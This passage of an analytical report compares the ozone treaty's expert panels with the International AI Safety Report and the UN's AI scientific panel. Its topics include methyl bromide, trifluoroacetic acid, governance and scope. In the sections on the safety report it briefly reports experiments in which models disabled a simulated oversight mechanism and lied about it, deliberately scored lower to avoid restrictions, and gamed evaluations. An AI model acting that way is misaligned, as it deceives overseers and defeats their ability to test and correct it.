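Governments did not simply adopt the committee's findings. TEAP issued a supplementary report, *Critical Use Nominations* (2003), in October 2003, and a month later the parties failed to agree on the first round of exemptions. They called a special meeting in Montreal in March 2004, where they allowed the United States about 8,900 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, or 35 per cent of what it had used in 1991. They also asked for a review of the committee's working procedures. The following year, governments received a draft of TEAP's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005).

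TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) records the last request for a methyl bromide exemption in 2025, two decades after the deadline for developed countries, and none in 2026. It puts the total phase-out of controlled uses at 62,000 tonnes over 30 years. The yearly cycle helped end the requests because growers had to explain each time why they still needed the gas, and the committee could compare their answers with what growers elsewhere were doing.

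The treaty exempts methyl bromide from its controls when it is used for fumigation before shipment or for quarantine, to keep out foreign pests, so governments need not justify each use. Producers made 8,935 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, and the amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has stopped falling. According to TEAP, effective alternatives exist for virtually all of the roughly 3,000 tonnes used before shipment, but some quarantine uses will probably need the gas for a long time. India and the United States account for more than 40 per cent of the total.

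A molecule of methyl bromide does the same damage to ozone whether it comes from a timber shipment or a strawberry field, but the two uses fall into different legal categories. The panel can only point this out, because its terms forbid it to recommend policy. Instead it uses a stock phrase to tell the parties what they "may wish to consider", in this case a limit on the pre-shipment exemption. At Kigali the parties cut the methyl bromide committee's routine reports to one every two years. That is reasonable now that nobody is asking for critical-use exemptions, but it means fewer regular reports on the uses that remain.

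### Dissent and industry ties

The technology panel and its committees write their reports by consensus, and the reports "must reflect any minority views appropriately". On paper this goes further than the IPCC's rule for governments, which lets them have an objection recorded on request. Dissent can also reach the parties because the panel may not rewrite committee reports. If the panel disagrees with a committee, the parties receive the committee's report together with the panel's comments.

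However, the rule does not define "appropriately", specify whether dissenters should give their names, or require the panel to keep a list of dissents. Finding out how often committee members dissented over methyl bromide, and whether the parties ever sided with them, requires searching some twenty years of technical reports. The rule gives dissenters a right to have their views included, but it does little to help delegates who are not looking for a dissent find it.

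Many committee members work for, or advise, companies with an interest in the committees' conclusions. The disclaimer in the technology panel's reports mentions "the companies and organizations that employ them". The argument for including these members is that the people who know whether a flour mill can use heat treatment instead of methyl bromide, or whether a new refrigerant will ruin a compressor, mostly work in those industries. Without them, a committee would have to take companies' claims on trust.

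The interests also conflict. *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption* (2005), the record of a US House hearing, includes a statement from the California Strawberry Commission and material from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and Dow AgroSciences, which sold competing fumigants. A grower gains if a committee finds that no alternative works, whereas Dow would have gained from the opposite finding.

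The parties' rules deal with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. Members must declare their interests every year and report any change within 30 days. These interests include patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, research grants and advice to governments, and those of a member's partner and dependants also count. Members may keep commercial secrets, but they must then stay out of all discussion of the topic. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict, and the guidelines expect members to hold different views.

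A member with a conflict of interest may have to leave the discussion, or may take part in it but not in the decision. If consultation fails, the technology panel can remove one of its members from a piece of work only if three-quarters of the other members agree. A committee's co-chairs can exclude an ordinary member themselves, and the member can appeal to the panel.

The rules also cover only current interests. In the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, co-chair Suely Carvalho discloses that she retired in 2013 as director of the UN Development Programme's Montreal Protocol unit. Her task force estimated how much money the treaty's fund needs, and the UN Development Programme is one of the agencies that spend that money. She left a long time ago, and few people outside those agencies know what the projects cost. The guidelines do not treat her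 old post as a conflict, but her declaration is public, so delegates can judge for themselves.

### An acid that does not go away

Several of the chemicals that replaced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) under the treaty leave behind trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) when they break down. Manufacturers first switched to chemicals that did less harm to ozone, then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. They are now moving to hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly and cause little warming.

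HFO-1234yf, a refrigerant used in car air conditioning, turns completely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). The two molecules weigh almost the same, so a tonne of leaked refrigerant becomes about a tonne of acid. Rain washes the acid out of the air into rivers, soil and groundwater, where almost nothing breaks it down. Plants take it up with water, and it stays in their leaves when the water evaporates.

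The effects panel has followed TFA for years. In a 2016 review, the toxicologist Keith Solomon, the panel's present co-chair Janet Bornman and others estimated that the sea held about 0.2 micrograms of TFA per litre at the start of the century. They calculated that continued use of the replacement chemicals until 2050 would add less than 7.5 per cent, or about 0.015 micrograms per litre, which they judged too small to be a risk to people or the environment. The panel's 2022 assessment also concluded that harm was very unlikely at current concentrations.

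*EEAP 2022*, a page on a refrigerant industry website, quotes some of the 2022 evidence. Researchers gave male rats drinking water with 30, 120 or 600 milligrams of TFA per litre for up to 412 days and measured liver enzymes in their blood. They saw no significant effect at 30 milligrams per litre. If the rats drank similar amounts at each dose, those on 30 milligrams per litre took in about 1.9 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. A 75 kg adult takes in about 0.1 milligrams a day in total, by an Austrian estimate, which is some 1,400 times less per kilogram.

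The panel's later statements are more guarded. In its 2024 update, *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone*, the panel noted that TFA is persistent, found everywhere and rising worldwide, and that scientists are still debating its sources, fate and toxicity. In November 2025 its co-chairs told the parties that the 2026 assessment would examine the risks from projected increases in TFA and two related acids, and that they also planned to look at lakes with no outflow, where the acid can build up.

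Arp, Gredelj and colleagues (2024) argued the contrary in *The Global Threat from the Irreversible Accumulation of Trifluoroacetic Acid (TFA)*. They reviewed 43 studies and found that average and maximum TFA concentrations in rain, rivers, groundwater, drinking water, soil and plants were all more than ten times higher after 2010 than before. Arctic ice from before 1989 held at most a few nanograms per litre, while a layer from 2017 held 150. They argued that exposure will keep rising as long as emissions continue, and that cleaning up is hardly possible. Reverse osmosis can remove TFA from drinking water, but it is expensive and typically wastes half the water.

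Arp and colleagues also disputed the finding that the risk is negligible. Other researchers had compared a projected 0.2 micrograms per litre in the oceans in 2100 with a level that did not harm algae in a laboratory. The answer depends heavily on which test and which safety factor an assessor uses:

| Threshold for aquatic life (micrograms per litre) | Basis | Projected ocean level of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
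| 0.12 | No-effect level of 120 in the most sensitive alga, divided by 1,000 because data are scarce | 1.7 times above |
| 56 | Level of 5,600 that slowed algal growth by a tenth, divided by 100 | 280 times below |
| 2,500 | No-effect level in another algal test, no safety factor | 12,500 times below |

All three numbers come from tests on algae. The first includes a large safety factor to allow for what nobody has tested, and the third includes none. Almost all the recent average figures for rivers and lakes are also above the first threshold. That reflects the safety factor more than any damage anyone has seen, but Arp and colleagues are right that the tests are short. Standard tests last 35 days for fish, 36 for crops and 90 for rats, while people and trees will take in TFA all their lives.

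Their broadest claim, that TFA meets the conditions for a "planetary boundary threat" (pollution that could disrupt the workings of the Earth), is weaker. One condition is that the pollutant has a disruptive effect "of which we are ignorant". They count it as met partly because concentrations already exceed some safety thresholds, and partly because unknown effects may exist. The second reason would apply to nearly any long-lasting chemical that spreads everywhere.

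Their best answer is the history of CFCs, which manufacturers adopted as safer than ammonia and sulphur dioxide decades before anyone knew what they did to ozone. When people cannot recover a chemical from the environment, waiting for proof of harm means accepting whatever harm it turns out to cause. The same reasoning applies to low-likelihood disasters such as ice-sheet collapse, except that here the accumulation is certain and the damage is unknown.

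### What European regulators decided in 2026

In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee agreed unanimously on a German proposal to classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, because it affects fetal development. According to ISPRA's *ECHA Risk Assessment Committee recommends classification* (2026), the committee also recommended making TFA the first substance the EU classifies as persistent, mobile and toxic. Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction* reported that the opinion goes next to the European Commission. These classifications describe what a chemical can do at some dose, not how many people it harms now. But the second label makes persistence part of the official hazard, while a comparison of today's doses leaves it out.

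The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) followed in July, lowering the amount of TFA that people can safely consume each day to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, about 3.5 times less than before, according to The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA* (2026). EFSA explains in its plain-language summary, *PLS* (2026), that it based the new value on changes in thyroid hormones.

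Austria's food safety agency, AGES, used the new limit to reassure the public. In *Trifluoroacetic acid*, it calculates that a 75 kg adult could safely take in 1,050 micrograms of TFA a day. Someone who eats 1.2 kg of fruit, vegetables and cereals and drinks two litres of water a day takes in about 100 micrograms. The agency concludes that TFA poses no health risk to the general public and is mainly an environmental issue.

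That calculation is consistent with the effects panel's view of the present, and it shows why Arp and colleagues are worried. They expect concentrations to rise at least tenfold in the coming decade. A tenfold rise would turn 100 micrograms into 1,000, nearly all of the safe amount. Their forecast may be too high, but a tenfold margin gives much less protection against a chemical that builds up than against one that washes away. Regulators have also just cut the safe amount by more than two-thirds, and could cut it again when they have better toxicity data.

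### Whose TFA counts

The size of the problem also depends on where the TFA comes from. The 2016 calculation makes the refrigerants' share look small by comparing it with the large amount already in the sea. Some scientists think most of that amount is natural, and Wolfgang and Raphael Dekant's 2023 review of TFA's effects on mammals repeated the view that most TFA in the environment comes from natural processes. Arp and colleagues reply that later work has discredited the evidence for natural sources, and that only growing human emissions can explain the recent rise. If they are right, the TFA already in the sea can't be treated as a harmless baseline, though the algae tests still apply to it.

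Human sources divide awkwardly between institutions. The effects panel's remit is the chemicals the treaty controls and their replacements. The European Food Safety Authority came to TFA as a residue of pesticides. Germany's environment agency has estimated the country's emissions from all the sources it could count:

| Source in Germany | TFA, tonnes a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerants and foam-blowing agents | About 2,000 | 80% |
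| Pesticides | About 457 | 18% |
| Human medicines | About 29 | 1% |

These figures leave out TFA from chemical factories, which the agency could not quantify. They are also hard to reconcile with rainfall measurements, which indicate that 68 to 98 tonnes of TFA fell on Germany in 2019. Much of the acid probably falls elsewhere, or the estimate is too high. A 2026 modelling study, *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence*, suggests that HFO-1234yf may now contribute more TFA across Europe than HFC-134a, the older car refrigerant it replaces. According to the study's introduction, there is little evidence that TFA is toxic at current environmental levels, but the data are limited.

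European pesticide rules have moved faster than the ozone treaty. *PFAS Pesticides*, a review of contamination in Italy, reports that the EU declined to renew its approval of the weedkiller flufenacet in 2025, partly because it forms TFA. PFAS, or "forever chemicals", are a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. *EU regulatory landscape on PFAS pesticides and TFA* (2026), a set of slides from the European Commission's DG SANTE, counts 30 approved pesticide ingredients in the family, 28 of which could generate TFA. *EFSA’s new health-based values for TFA urge the ban of PFAS pesticides* (2026), from the campaign group PAN Europe, argues for banning all of them. If Germany's figures are roughly right, a complete ban would still leave about four-fifths of the counted emissions.

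Whether TFA counts as a PFAS has legal consequences. The EU's drinking-water threshold for total PFAS is 0.5 micrograms per litre. A report by environmental groups, which Arp and colleagues cite, found that 79 per cent of European surface water and groundwater samples exceeded it, and that TFA made up more than 98 per cent of the PFAS by weight. If regulators leave TFA out of the total, most of those samples fall below the threshold.

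The effects panel told the parties in 2025 that some PFAS are toxic or build up in living things, that this "does not hold true for all PFAS", and that no definition of PFAS is universally adopted. In a joint introduction to the subject, the three panels find that nearly a third of the gases the treaty controls count as PFAS under at least one common definition. They do not judge between the definitions. This is prudent because the panels may not recommend policy, but it leaves the parties to work out how much the choice of definition matters.

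New experiments would settle some of this disagreement. SETAC (2026), a scientific society for environmental toxicology, reported that its May session on TFA in Maastricht overflowed into the hallway but included no new experimental data on toxicity. Without such data, each side can keep relying on the same few studies of rats and algae.

### How much is procedure and how much is an easier problem

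The ozone panels began with an unusually manageable problem. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the replacements. All the chemicals did the same kind of damage, so the treaty could rate each one by a single number, its ozone-depletion potential. By the time the panels first reported, governments had already agreed on which harm mattered and signed a treaty about it, so experts could work on what could replace the chemicals.

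The same procedure has produced slower and messier results on harder problems. Thousands of farms used methyl bromide, and ending its critical uses took twenty years longer than planned. Aircraft still depend on halon 1301, a fire suppressant that damages ozone, and designs now in production will need it for at least another 50 years. The technology panel expects stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, and knows of no new agent under development that could replace it. Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a by-product of some replacement chemicals, has many sources and no agreed harm. Its ozone-depletion potential is zero, so the treaty's measure of harm does not capture it.

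Money is a third explanation for the treaty's success, after procedure and luck. By December 2025 the fund for developing countries had authorised $4.38 billion. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls the fund "the engine" of that success. A poor country with a budget for new factory equipment has much less reason to dispute the science.

Procedure still deserves part of the credit. Substitutes were available partly because the technology panel's committees kept finding out which ones worked in which crop or compressor, and at what cost. Governments believed industry engineers who told them a change was feasible, because the engineers had something to lose by being wrong. The science panel's measurements also give the parties an independent check on what countries report, as the HFC-23 gap shows.

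It is less clear that keeping governments out of the text caused the trust. The trust may instead have made it possible to keep them out. The parties can argue over tonnages and budgets at their own annual meeting, so they have less need to argue over the wording of a summary. They also choose the questions and appoint the technology panel. Climate delegates, by contrast, have treated the wording of an IPCC summary as part of the bargaining over who should cut emissions. Shutting them out of the text would not remove that motive, and some might reject the summary altogether.

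The next few years will put the procedure under more strain than CFCs did. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing on the treaty's 2016 extension to HFCs, reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all parties have met their first targets. It also warns that demand for air conditioning is growing too fast for a change of refrigerant to be enough on its own. If HFOs fill much of that demand, TFA will rise too. For its new assessment, due at the secretariat in December 2026, the effects panel must decide how much weight to give a possible harm that would be irreversible but that nobody has yet observed.

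## The International AI Safety Report: a chair who decides and footnotes for dissent

Expert committees settle the wording of ozone reports, and governments settle the wording of IPCC summaries. In the International AI Safety Report, the final decision belongs to the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. The British government commissioned him after hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared review of the science.

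Bengio's team published an interim edition in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the report has a suitable long-term international home.

### The chair's powers

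The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures, gives the chair the final decision on the International AI Safety Report's scope and content, down to the wording. He also appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, with one member for each country invited to Bletchley and others for the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report.

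The chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and the secretariat must offer those who still disagree a footnote or appendix noting their views. The IPCC similarly records a government's disagreement, but only if the government asks.

The option to record dissent in the report does not extend to the writers or senior advisers, who include people with sharply opposed views. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, have argued that AI is better understood as a "normal technology".

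### One dissenter in three editions

The interim edition, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, has an appendix headed "Differing views", and both of its entries come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the report's tone "excessively negative" and feared policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to assess what generative AI does to education, information and democracy. He called the treatment of human rights assessments, which check a system for such harms before anyone uses it, a "significant omission".

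The 2025 and 2026 editions have no such appendix, and their executive summaries contain no footnoted objections. The UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still describes the option. Perhaps the chair addressed most objections during drafting. The key findings of the 2025 edition close with a warning that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism", which partly addresses Seoighe's first complaint. Advisers who hold government posts may also find it awkward to disagree in print. The published editions don't show which explanation is right. Contributors to the 2025 edition wrote that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major".

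### What the scope leaves out

All three editions cover only general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, explains that this kind of AI has advanced fastest and that researchers understand its risks least. The editions leave out "narrow" AI, built for one task, even though it can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations. They also leave out autonomous weapons, which governments discuss elsewhere, and do not fully cover AI's benefits.

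Suppose a bank uses a program built only to score loan applications, and the program turns down women more often than equally creditworthy men. No edition of the report covers that harm. If the bank got the same result from a general-purpose chatbot, the harm would fall under the 2025 edition's section on bias, but the 2026 edition has no such section.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment because they thought a careful review was most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and because they expected other bodies, including the panel created by the UN General Assembly, to cover the broader effects. They also left human rights to other bodies, so Seoighe's second request now falls largely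 outside the report's remit.

### Established harms and emerging risks

The 2025 key findings used "emerging" differently, separating harms that were "already well established" from risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging". The 2026 definition covers both, because it depends on where a risk comes from and not on whether anyone has suffered it yet. AI-enabled fraud, an established harm in 2025, is therefore an emerging risk in 2026, although it is no less certain.

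The contents pages show how the space changed. These counts run from the start of each section to the start of the next:

| Subject | Status in the 2025 key findings | Pages, 2025 | Pages, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content, scams and abuse images | Established | 5 | 5 |
| Unreliable systems | Established | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | Established | 8 | No section |
| Privacy | Established | 5 | No section |
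| Loss of control | Emerging | 10 | 8 |
| Cyberattacks | Emerging | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Emerging | 9 | 7 |
| Labour market | Emerging | 9 | 5 |
| Manipulation of opinion | Not listed | 5 | 7 |
| Environment | Not listed | 11 | No section |
| Copyright | Not listed | 5 | No section |
| Market concentration | Not listed | 5 | No section |
| Global divide in AI research | Not listed | 4 | No section |
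| Human autonomy | Not listed | No section | 7 |

The four established harms had 22 pages in 2025, against 10 for loss of control. In 2026 only two of those harms remained, with 10 pages against 8 for loss of control. Although the coverage of loss of control got shorter, its share of the risk sections rose from about 11 per cent to about 16 per cent because so much other material was cut. Page counts are a crude measure, and some of the remaining pages also deal with damage happening now. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are actively using general-purpose AI.

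The present-day harms that stayed in the report are not well measured either. The 2025 edition found that reports of harmful fake content were common but that reliable statistics on its frequency were lacking. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that the harm was well documented but that systematic data on its prevalence and severity were still limited. An IPCC author can start from a count of heat deaths, but nobody has a comparable count of people harmed by AI-generated sexual images. There are no numbers for loss of control either, so a reader can't use numbers to rank the two harms.

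### The evidence dilemma

Both full editions describe an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities can change quickly, while researchers need time to collect evidence of their effects. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have spread. The 2025 edition gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

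The two editions describe the risks of acting too early and waiting too long a little differently. The 2025 edition said early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could make mitigation impossible. That wording favours acting. The 2026 edition adds that early interventions may be "even harmful", which is fairer to governments that worry about bad regulation. Neither edition specifies how much evidence is enough, and the contributors would probably call this a policy question, since their rules forbid recommendations.

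Some AI companies and governments are trying an approach like the port planner's step-by-step response to an uncertain ice sheet. They use early-warning tests that trigger extra safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability. This approach depends on reliable tests, but a model, unlike an ice sheet, can behave differently when it is being measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

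### How the editions describe disagreement over loss of control

The 2026 edition defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Bengio and colleagues say this would require capabilities that could defeat human oversight, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do damage. They leave out of this category cases where people gradually lose control by handing over too many decisions, but cover some of this under human autonomy.

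In 2025, the contributors reported "broad consensus" that the general-purpose AI of the time could not pose a risk of loss of control. For the next several years, some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it modestly likely but severe enough to justify attention. The 2026 key information has only two positions, that loss of control is "implausible" or that it is "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. The second position now covers the experts who think the outcome likely, in milder wording, although the section adds that some experts consider human extinction plausible.

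Neither wording attaches a probability or a confidence level like the IPCC's. This avoids false precision, but neither wording shows how many experts hold each view, so a minister can't tell whether the sceptics are a handful or a majority. Bengio and colleagues do call loss of control a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", which is harder to misread as "improbable" than the IPCC's "low-likelihood, high-impact".

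Bengio and colleagues also explain that the disagreement is about how capable AI will become, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. They separate those questions from what researchers have observed. In one laboratory experiment, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not combine such behaviours over long periods in the real world.

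That judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025. At the time, agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. They now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The judgement needs reassessing sooner than the IPCC's five-to-seven-year report cycle would allow.

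### Speed, independence and one person's judgement

Speed is the best argument for giving the chair so much power. The interim edition took about six months. Writing of the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3 that were much better than any earlier model's. Bengio added a signed note before publication in January. He called one result a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach, and wrote that readers should interpret the risk assessments with it in mind. The team also published two updates between the annual editions, the first on capabilities in October (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) and the second on safeguards in November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

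The design also prevents governments from changing the text. Delegates cannot delete paragraphs in late-night negotiations, and Seoighe's complaint about tone went into an appendix instead of softening the summary. This independence has limits, because Britain runs part of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Several panel members have also been government officials, though the panel can only advise.

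The first objection to the design concerns the chair's own views and affiliations. Bengio has warned publicly that AI could threaten human existence, and he makes the final decisions on a report that describes experts as divided over that question. Including contributors who disagree with him is a safeguard, but he selects them himself. In the 2026 edition, his affiliations also include LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI that makes predictions without acting on its own. The section on loss of control briefly mentions this line of research as one possible safeguard. The contributors' page discloses the affiliation, but the report's rules call only for transparency, whereas the ozone panels' rules can require a member with a conflict of interest to leave a discussion.

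The chair used his power more in narrowing the scope than in any sentence about extinction. Unlike an IPCC outline, the new scope did not need governments' agreement. Bengio explains the change, made "following extensive consultation", in a few lines of his foreword and does not say whether any adviser objected. His reason is sensible if the other bodies do the work he leaves to them. If they don't, the best-known international review of AI's dangers will have dropped harms such as a chatbot refusing a woman a loan while keeping a risk that may never happen.

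Bengio excluded companies from the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but later invited their comments because they do much of the relevant research. Each edition's reference list uses an asterisk to mark sources that AI companies published and preprints for which they employ at least half of the authors. Readers can quickly see which claims rest on a company's own work, and the ozone committees could easily copy the practice.

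### Who backed the 2026 edition

Governments back the report by nominating an adviser and letting their country's name appear, but they do not approve the text. Thirty countries backed the 2025 edition, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. The UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, still includes an American nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce.

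The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is the only country from the earlier list that is missing. Bengio said in February 2026 that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to put the country's name to the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The refusal may have been about the content or part of a wider retreat from international bodies, since the order withdrawing from the IPCC and IPBES came a month earlier. The report has no approval session for the United States to hold up, so it was published without the country's name.

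Governments that stayed can emphasise the issues that suit them. India hosted the summit where the 2026 edition was presented, and the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw used his foreword to stress fair access to computing power and data. The 2025 edition covered this in a section on the global divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition has no such section. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page updated in June, says evidence of real-world harm is growing. It gives cyberattacks, misleading information and labour market risks as examples, and does not mention loss of control.

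American companies remained involved after their government left. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the industry reviewers of the 2026 edition.

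## The UN's scientific panel on AI and its first disputes in 2026

Bengio and his team cut bias, privacy, copyright and the environment from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report partly because they expected a new UN panel to cover them. In March 2026, a month after that edition came out, the panel's members elected Bengio as one of two co-chairs. The other is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who has documented how social media platforms spread disinformation.

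The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by consensus in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel reviews existing research and writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also issue thematic briefs, shorter papers on single subjects, when its members think one is needed. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for all governments, where the panel presents its annual report.

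### Who chose the members

Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for the 40 seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 candidates, and in February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate told the Assembly that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, although the resolution creating it had passed without a vote six months earlier. No country may have more than two members. The United States, China and Germany each have two, and eight members come from African countries.

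Developing countries broadly wanted seats on the panel and help getting the computing power and skills they lack. Most richer countries apart from the United States also supported the panel, but they put more weight on expertise and on keeping the findings free of government influence. The selection criteria gave something to both groups by requiring Guterres to look for outstanding expertise and for a balance of regions, of men and women, and of developing and developed countries, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations.

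Panel members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from any government. Governments do not approve their text, and the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The General Assembly held a briefing on the panel on 19 June, twelve days before the first report came out (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026), but delegates could not change the text. The panel also chooses the subjects of its briefs, which gives it more freedom than the ozone panels, whose questions come from the treaty's parties.

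Governments still influence the panel by appointing its members and setting each report's due date. Germany, Japan and Spain paid for the panel's work, along with the Omidyar Network, a private fund built on technology wealth. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, but staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

The resolution also excludes military matters from the panel's work. The panel can assess whether AI would help a terrorist make a virus, but not whether it would help an army make the same one. It also can't assess autonomous weapons, which the International AI Safety Report excludes too, so neither of the two main international reviews of AI covers them.

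### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. Members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They intended to consult outside experts more widely afterwards.

After an overview of the evidence, the report covers seven domains:

| Domain | Pages |
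|---|---|
| AI science and its likely course | 4 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 |
| The economy | 1 |
| Security, systems and the environment | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 |

Each domain's page count runs from the page where it starts to the page where the next one starts. The list covers more than Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report. It includes benefits, such as an eye-screening programme that has reached more than 600,000 people in India. It also includes some narrow AI, which the safety report leaves out, though general-purpose systems are the main subject.

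By one estimate, 1.2 million children across 11 countries in the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. This is close to the kind of count that the International AI Safety Report found missing. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has mistranslated smallpox as syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

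Writing at this speed led to errors. The panel states in the executive summary that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the chapter on the economy, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, applies only to the United States and is measured against 1940. The summary also credits automated chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, but in the overview the tenfold increase is in the data they produce. The errors are small, but a second round of review tends to catch mistakes like these, and many ministers will read only the summary.

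The panel's mandate, like the IPCC's, is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but members did not always manage this. They wrote that companies need "legal incentives" to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent governance change is to regulate the design of persuasive systems, not just their output. They also called a UN-based platform a promising place for governments and AI companies to talk, which is an awkward suggestion from a UN panel, even an independent one.

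### How much space each kind of harm gets

The executive summary's passage on risk covers present harms in one paragraph and possible catastrophes in the next. The first paragraph has 128 words, counting a hyphenated term as one word, and its examples include AI-generated child abuse images, deaths linked to chatbots that agreed with whatever vulnerable users told them, and cyberattacks. The second has 146 words, opens with "Looking ahead" and deals mainly with misuse and loss of control. A third paragraph, of 41 words, is about the concentration of power and fits neither group.

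So the summary gives the two subjects almost equal space. The two paragraphs overlap, though, because the panel lists fraud as an example of what might lead to catastrophe, and criminals already use AI for fraud.

The panel set out its findings on the seven domains in 71 "key points", three of which mention loss of control or the difficulty of keeping control over autonomous systems. The domains on human rights and on culture and child safety have 21 key points between them, and most of those concern effects that people already feel. Three boxed case studies, none of them about loss of control, describe harm that has already happened (deaths after conversations with chatbots, deepfakes in elections, and medical mistranslation).

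These counts don't measure how strongly the panel worded each point, and readers may remember a sentence on human extinction longer than a page on translation. But the counts show that the answer depends on which part of the report one reads.

The subjects that Bengio's other report had left to bodies like this one fared unevenly:

| Subject dropped from the International AI Safety Report in 2026 | Treatment in the UN panel's preliminary report |
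|---|---|
| Market concentration | A section of the overview |
| Global divide in AI | A section of the overview |
| Environment | One key point and an evidence gap, with a possible brief to follow |
| Privacy | Short passages on surveillance and data collection |
| Bias | Two short entries in the overview, and more on languages that AI serves badly |
| Copyright | Two passing mentions |

The two entries on bias total 67 words, while the overview's entry on loss of control has 84, and they include no numbers or specific cases. Both reports therefore offer very little to a woman whose bank refuses her a loan because of a biased program. The International AI Safety Report left this problem to others, and the UN panel noted only that such discrimination exists and is illegal in most countries.

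### Seven gaps in the evidence

At the end of the report, the panel lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions":

- whether gains on single tasks add up to growth across an economy
- what AI does to jobs
- how far it helps people outside governments to make biological or chemical weapons
- its use of energy, water and minerals
- its global supply chain
- whether rules and standards for AI work in practice
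- its effects on individuals and on society over time

The list, which the panel offered as examples, does not include loss of control. Elsewhere the panel describes keeping control of AI agents as an unsolved problem, but that leaves out the uncertainty about how likely loss of control is. This uncertainty is arguably the largest gap of all, and a reader could take its omission as a sign that the panel had reached a firm view.

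The panel was much more open about disagreement over the economy. It reported that employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It set out growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten or more, and noted that experts mostly disagree about how labour markets will absorb AI rather than whether AI will advance. But on loss of control, the panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, and recorded no other view. Five months earlier, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had described experts as divided on that subject.

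### "Broad, but not unilateral"

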